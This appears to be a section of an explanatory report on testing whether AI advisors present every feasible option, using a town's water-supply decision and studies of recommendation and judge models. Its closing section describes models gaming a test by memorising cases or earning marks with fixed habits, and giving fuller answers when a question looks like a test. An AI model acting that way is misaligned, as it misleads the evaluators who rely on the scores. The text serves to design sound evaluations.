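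These figures are not failure rates, because visitors don't need a list of 4,776 venues, and a late-night bar is no use to a family with small children. To measure coverage fairly, the tester would have to know which venues suited each visitor, as Lo did for each renter.

In the same study, venues with a website had 1.92 times the odds of being recommended, and venues with more reviews, listed prices or more mentions on the web were also more likely to be recommended. A venue's star rating had no detectable link with whether the systems recommended it, but among the venues in an answer, those with higher ratings were more likely to come first. These are correlations, but if the same holds for engineering, the retrofit or the new well may be missing for reasons unrelated to its merits.

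Pitenin found that the systems recommended permanently closed venues 93 times, while only one recommended name was probably invented. Suggesting that a town buy water from a neighbour that has stopped selling it would be the same kind of error as recommending a closed venue. A tester therefore has to check that each alternative exists and is available now.

Pitenin's method also shows how much work it takes to make a complete list. The map service used for the census returned at most 20 venues per search, so whenever a search returned 20, Pitenin split the area and searched each part. Pitenin then compared the census with an independent directory and looked up venues that the AI systems had named but the census lacked. Testers of other advisors should do the same and, before scoring, add to their list any workable option that an advisor finds.

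Answers also varied a great deal. When Pitenin repeated a question to the same system, on average only 22% to 45% of the venues named in either of two answers appeared in both. One answer is therefore a poor basis for judging an advisor. Norly, the company that funded and conducted the study, discloses a commercial interest in the subject, but it published its plan before collecting the main data.

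### Options that never appear and options the model rejects

When an advisor recommends only the plant, a tester cannot tell whether it overlooked the retrofit or considered and rejected it. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026) separate these two cases in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* by splitting advice into stages. A model has to read the request, list candidates, remove those that break a requirement, and choose among the rest.

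They describe 19 ways this can go wrong, three of which matter most here. The model's list of candidates may lack any good option (omission). The model may discard a product that meets every requirement (false infeasibility). Or it may misread the request, for example by turning "SUV or minivan" into "SUV only", and so exclude a whole class of products before considering any of them. Omission may call for a better search, while false infeasibility calls for better checking.

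To measure the stages, the researchers took requests for advice from Reddit and recorded the products people mentioned in their replies. They had Llama-70B, an open model, list up to 40 products for each request and then, in a separate step, choose one from its own list.

| Product | Lists that contained a product from the replies | Choices of such a product when the list contained one |
|---|---|---|
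| Laptops | 95.5% | 47.0% |
| Cars | 76.6% | 26.5% |
| Headphones | 57.1% | 39.3% |

For laptops, the model nearly always listed a product from the replies but recommended one less than half the time. For headphones, it often listed none. Scoring only the final recommendation would have hidden this difference.

The low rates of choice do not show that the advice was bad, because products mentioned on Reddit are not necessarily good. Some of the recorded names came from criticism, and some were fragments such as "Sony is". When the researchers kept only the headphones that people had endorsed, GPT-5.4's rate of choosing a listed product fell from 24.0% to 7.7%. A careless reference list can therefore change a score more than switching models would.

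Checking products against the facts also takes a lot of work. In another part of the study, the researchers examined 3,129 car recommendations for users who had asked for a specific transmission or drivetrain. They could tell whether the car met the requirement in only 390 cases, and in 34 of those it didn't. For the rest, they usually lacked evidence about the exact version of the car. A tester checking whether a retrofit is feasible will often have the same difficulty.

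### Scoring the water manager's advisor

The water example is small enough to score by hand. Four of its six ideas are feasible: the plant, the retrofit, the neighbour's water and the new well. The table compares the original advisor with two others. One says that all six ideas would work, and the other says only "Build the plant".

| Measure | Original advisor | "All six would work" | "Build the plant" |
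|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible options presented as open (coverage) | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Feasible options never mentioned | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Claims of infeasibility that are false | 1 of 3 | No claims | No claims |
| Feasibility judgements that are wrong | 1 of 4 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 1 |

Each measure is misleading on its own. The second advisor gets a perfect score for coverage, although it would send the manager to apply for an extension that the law forbids. The third gets a perfect score for accuracy because it makes only one judgement. The original advisor is wrong in a smaller share of its judgements than the second, but its mistakes are harder to discover.

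No single score is enough, so a tester should report all four and record whether the advisor said or implied "only". This record separates the original advisor from the third one, which has the same coverage but has not told the manager to stop looking. Coverage should count an option only if the advisor presents a sensible version of it. For example, an advisor that suggests bringing water from the neighbour by tanker truck has not covered bringing it by pipe.

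*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests, shows the same split between accuracy and coverage on a larger scale. The tests use puzzles for which a computer can list every valid answer, such as finding all the arrangements of blocks that look the same from above. They measure the share of a model's answers that are valid, the share that do not repeat earlier ones, and the share of all valid answers that the model finds. On puzzles with 125 or 160 valid answers, every answer from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 was valid, but the models repeated themselves and so found only 58% to 79% of the valid answers.

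On smaller puzzles of the same kinds, the best models found nearly all the solutions. *Benchmarking LLM Next-Step Recommendations with Knowledge Space Theory* (2026) also reports complete success on small sets, in a test of which topics a student is ready to learn next. Three models found every correct set under one prompt, while a fourth, Claude Fable 5, did best under another. Models can therefore give complete lists when the possibilities are few and well defined. The town has only four feasible options, but unlike the puzzles, its problem doesn't come with a rule for generating them.

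### Asking the same advisor again

Without a complete list, a tester can still look for contradictions between an advisor's answers. The simplest check uses two fresh conversations. The tester asks what the town should do in one, then gives the same facts in the other and asks for every distinct way to meet the limit. If the new well appears only in the second answer, the advisor could produce the option but did not offer it. The tester then has to find out whether the well is feasible, since an advisor asked for many options may include some that would not work.

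Both questions need repeating. If an advisor mentions an option with probability p in each answer, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent answers is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

An option that appears in 5% of answers has only a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 attempts, and a 95% chance requires 59 attempts. A tester who has asked five times therefore cannot conclude that the advisor is unable to suggest the well. This check also cannot reveal an option that the advisor never produces in either kind of conversation.

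To check whether an advisor has wrongly ruled out an option, the tester can ask about each option separately: "Can a retrofit meet the limit within three years? If not, which requirement does it fail?" In the engineering tests with beams and disks, some models judged feasibility much better when that was the only question. If the advisor called the retrofit unworkable in its recommendation but calls it feasible when asked separately, one of the answers must be wrong. The tester should also ask about ideas known to be infeasible, such as the legal extension, because otherwise an advisor that says yes to everything will pass.

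This check fails when the advisor makes the same mistake both times. If it wrongly assumes that the new filters remove 70% of the contaminant, it will reject the retrofit both times. An engineer can verify that figure if the tester asks the advisor for it. The check also does not cover options that neither the tester nor the advisor has named.

A third check is to reverse the council's stated leaning while keeping the facts the same, using paired requests like those used by Pradhan and colleagues and by Betley and colleagues. The recommendation may reasonably change, because the council's wishes count, but the set of feasible options should not. The tester should therefore compare the lists of feasible options as well as the recommendations.

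*The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* describes a test of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the cases of 67 patients with a brain aneurysm (a weak bulge in an artery) that had not burst. The researchers kept the medical facts of each case the same but changed who was speaking and how anxious the patient sounded. When the request described the patient in the third person, every model committed to a recommendation in every case. When the patient wrote in the first person and was anxious about treatment, Claude declined to commit in 13 of the 67 cases. All three models also recommended surgical clipping less often to patients who wrote in the first person.

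Some of that change could be good advice, since a patient's fear of surgery is a reason to prefer another treatment, though it doesn't make clipping impossible. A researcher could also ask each model which treatments are medically possible, to see whether the wording changes which treatments the model lists or only which one it recommends.

Like a reward for consistency, this check misses an advisor that wrongly rejects the retrofit in both versions.

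### Lists made by experts

People who know the subject can find options that the advisor never produces. The tester gives several engineers the same facts the advisor received and asks each to list the feasible options before seeing the advisor's answer or one another's. The order matters because people who start from someone else's list tend not to notice what it lacks, as the research on fault trees found.

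Separate lists also make it possible to estimate how many options everyone has missed. Biologists use the method, called capture–recapture, to count animals, and Pitenin used a version of it to check the restaurant census. If one engineer lists A options, a second lists B, and C options appear on both lists, the estimated total is

A × B / C.

Suppose the first engineer lists the plant, the retrofit and the neighbour's water, and the second lists the plant, the retrofit and the well. The estimated total number of options is 3 × 3 / 2 = 4.5. Together they have found four, so they have probably not missed many. If their lists had shared only one option, the estimate would have been nine, and the tester should have asked more people. With so few options the estimate is very rough, and it is too low if the engineers tend to overlook the same things. Two specialists in treatment plants could agree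 completely and both forget that the town could buy water, so at least one of the experts should come from another field.

Experts can overlook things that an AI system finds. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* compares hospital cancer specialists' plans for 17 patients with those of two language models. In one case, a model flagged a finding on a scan that nobody had followed up, and the specialists changed their recommendation. If the tester had treated the specialists' first plan as the complete answer, the model would have been marked down for a correct suggestion. The engineers should therefore finish their own lists and then review every extra option the advisor proposes.

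Written standards are easier to use as a reference, but weaker. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, three critical care physicians reviewed a model's advice on helping patients breathe. They found that 95% of the recommendations followed the medical guidelines, but they agreed with only 65% of them, and in 6 of the 20 cases the answer lacked clinically important information. An advisor on water could likewise follow an engineering manual completely and still omit something this town needs to know.

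### Strengthening a weak alternative

The tester needs another check to tell whether a listed alternative is a decoy. The tester rewrites each alternative in the strongest form the limits allow, then checks whether anyone would still want the original. In the town's case, the stronger form of the tanker trucks is a pipe. The trucks could start next month, but that matters little to a town with three years, so the advisor has listed a decoy and left out the real option.

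The tester can also ask the advisor to compare its recommendation with the strengthened alternative, but should do so in a fresh conversation that doesn't reveal which option the advisor recommended. Hallak and colleagues ran a similar comparison without strengthening the alternative. They showed each of six models its own car recommendation next to a car mentioned on Reddit, once in each order. The models preferred the Reddit car in both orders in 1.9% to 6.5% of the comparisons.

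Showing both orders was necessary because the smallest model, Llama-8B, chose whichever car came first in about a quarter of its comparisons. Labels and stated sources can also affect a choice. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) offered models equally acceptable options and found that labels made the choices uneven in 743 of 1,053 tests. Models also scored the same text slightly higher when the researchers attributed it to them rather than to another model.

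If the advisor switches to the strengthened alternative, its first answer was not a trustworthy comparison. If it does not switch, the result is harder to interpret, because the plant may be better or the advisor may just favour plants. The comparison also depends on someone thinking of the pipe. A tester without engineering knowledge could ask a water supplier how it would normally deliver that much water.

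### When language models do the marking

Researchers often use other language models, known as judges, to mark the thousands of answers a large test produces. Judges are poor at noticing what an answer leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes this problem in AI-written notes of medical consultations. Rewording the instructions or having several judges vote did not make the judges reliable. They did much better when the researchers listed the facts from the consultation and had the judge check whether the note contained each one.

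The same change would help with advice. The tester can ask a judge four questions, such as "Does this answer present buying the neighbour's water as possible?", instead of asking whether the answer omits any feasible option. Engineers must again list the options first, so a judge can save marking time but cannot replace them.

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) found a similar weakness when models marked worked solutions. The largest judge model objected to 29.3% of the solutions that contained an invented fact, but to only 4.7% of those missing a necessary step. Passing a solution with a missing step can be reasonable because a reader may be able to fill it in, but a manager cannot work out a missing well from the rest of the advisor's answer.

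A judge also needs the facts the advice depends on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives an example of a fluent, careful-looking answer whose error a judge could catch only by checking it against a source passage, which the judge did not have. Without the filter's data sheet, a judge grading the claim "the retrofit cannot meet the limit" can assess only how plausible it sounds.

A judge model can also share the advisor's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same error. If both models have learned that old plants are not worth upgrading, the judge will approve the false claim about the retrofit.

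Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers and measured the average correlation ρ between their errors. The number of independent judges that n real ones are worth is approximately

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of questions, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges (3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56)). All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones when deciding whether one sentence followed from another.

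Neither experiment asked judges about feasible options, so the correlation could be higher or lower for that task. A tester can measure it by having engineers mark a random sample of the same answers. The sample should include answers that all the judges agreed on, because disagreements won't reveal a mistake that every judge made.

### When models learn the test

A published test becomes less useful if developers train on it. A model could memorise that the town's missing options are the neighbour and the well, or it could learn to earn marks without any judgement, for example by always listing four options and calling three feasible.

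Some tests accidentally reward a habit like this. In one experiment, Hallak and colleagues had models choose among five products, one from the Reddit replies and four popular ones. A rule that always picked the least popular product, whatever the request, scored higher than every model. Before trusting a test, a researcher should try a few such rules on it. If "call everything feasible" or "always mention a neighbour" scores well, the test needs different cases.

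One remedy is to write each case in two versions that differ in a single fact, as Yang and Wang did with their mechanics problems. For example, the retrofit works in the version where the filters remove 80% of the contaminant and fails in the version where they remove 70%. Other pairs can vary whether the neighbour's water is clean or contaminated, or whether the well is productive or dry. The advisor scores a point only if it is right about both versions. An advisor that always answers "feasible" would be right about half of the individual versions but score zero on the pairs, and one that guesses at random would score 25% on the pairs.

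Developers should not see the final cases in advance, and researchers should replace them regularly. Most cases should look like ordinary requests, because a model may give a full list of alternatives when the question looks like a test but name only the plant when a manager asks what the town should do.
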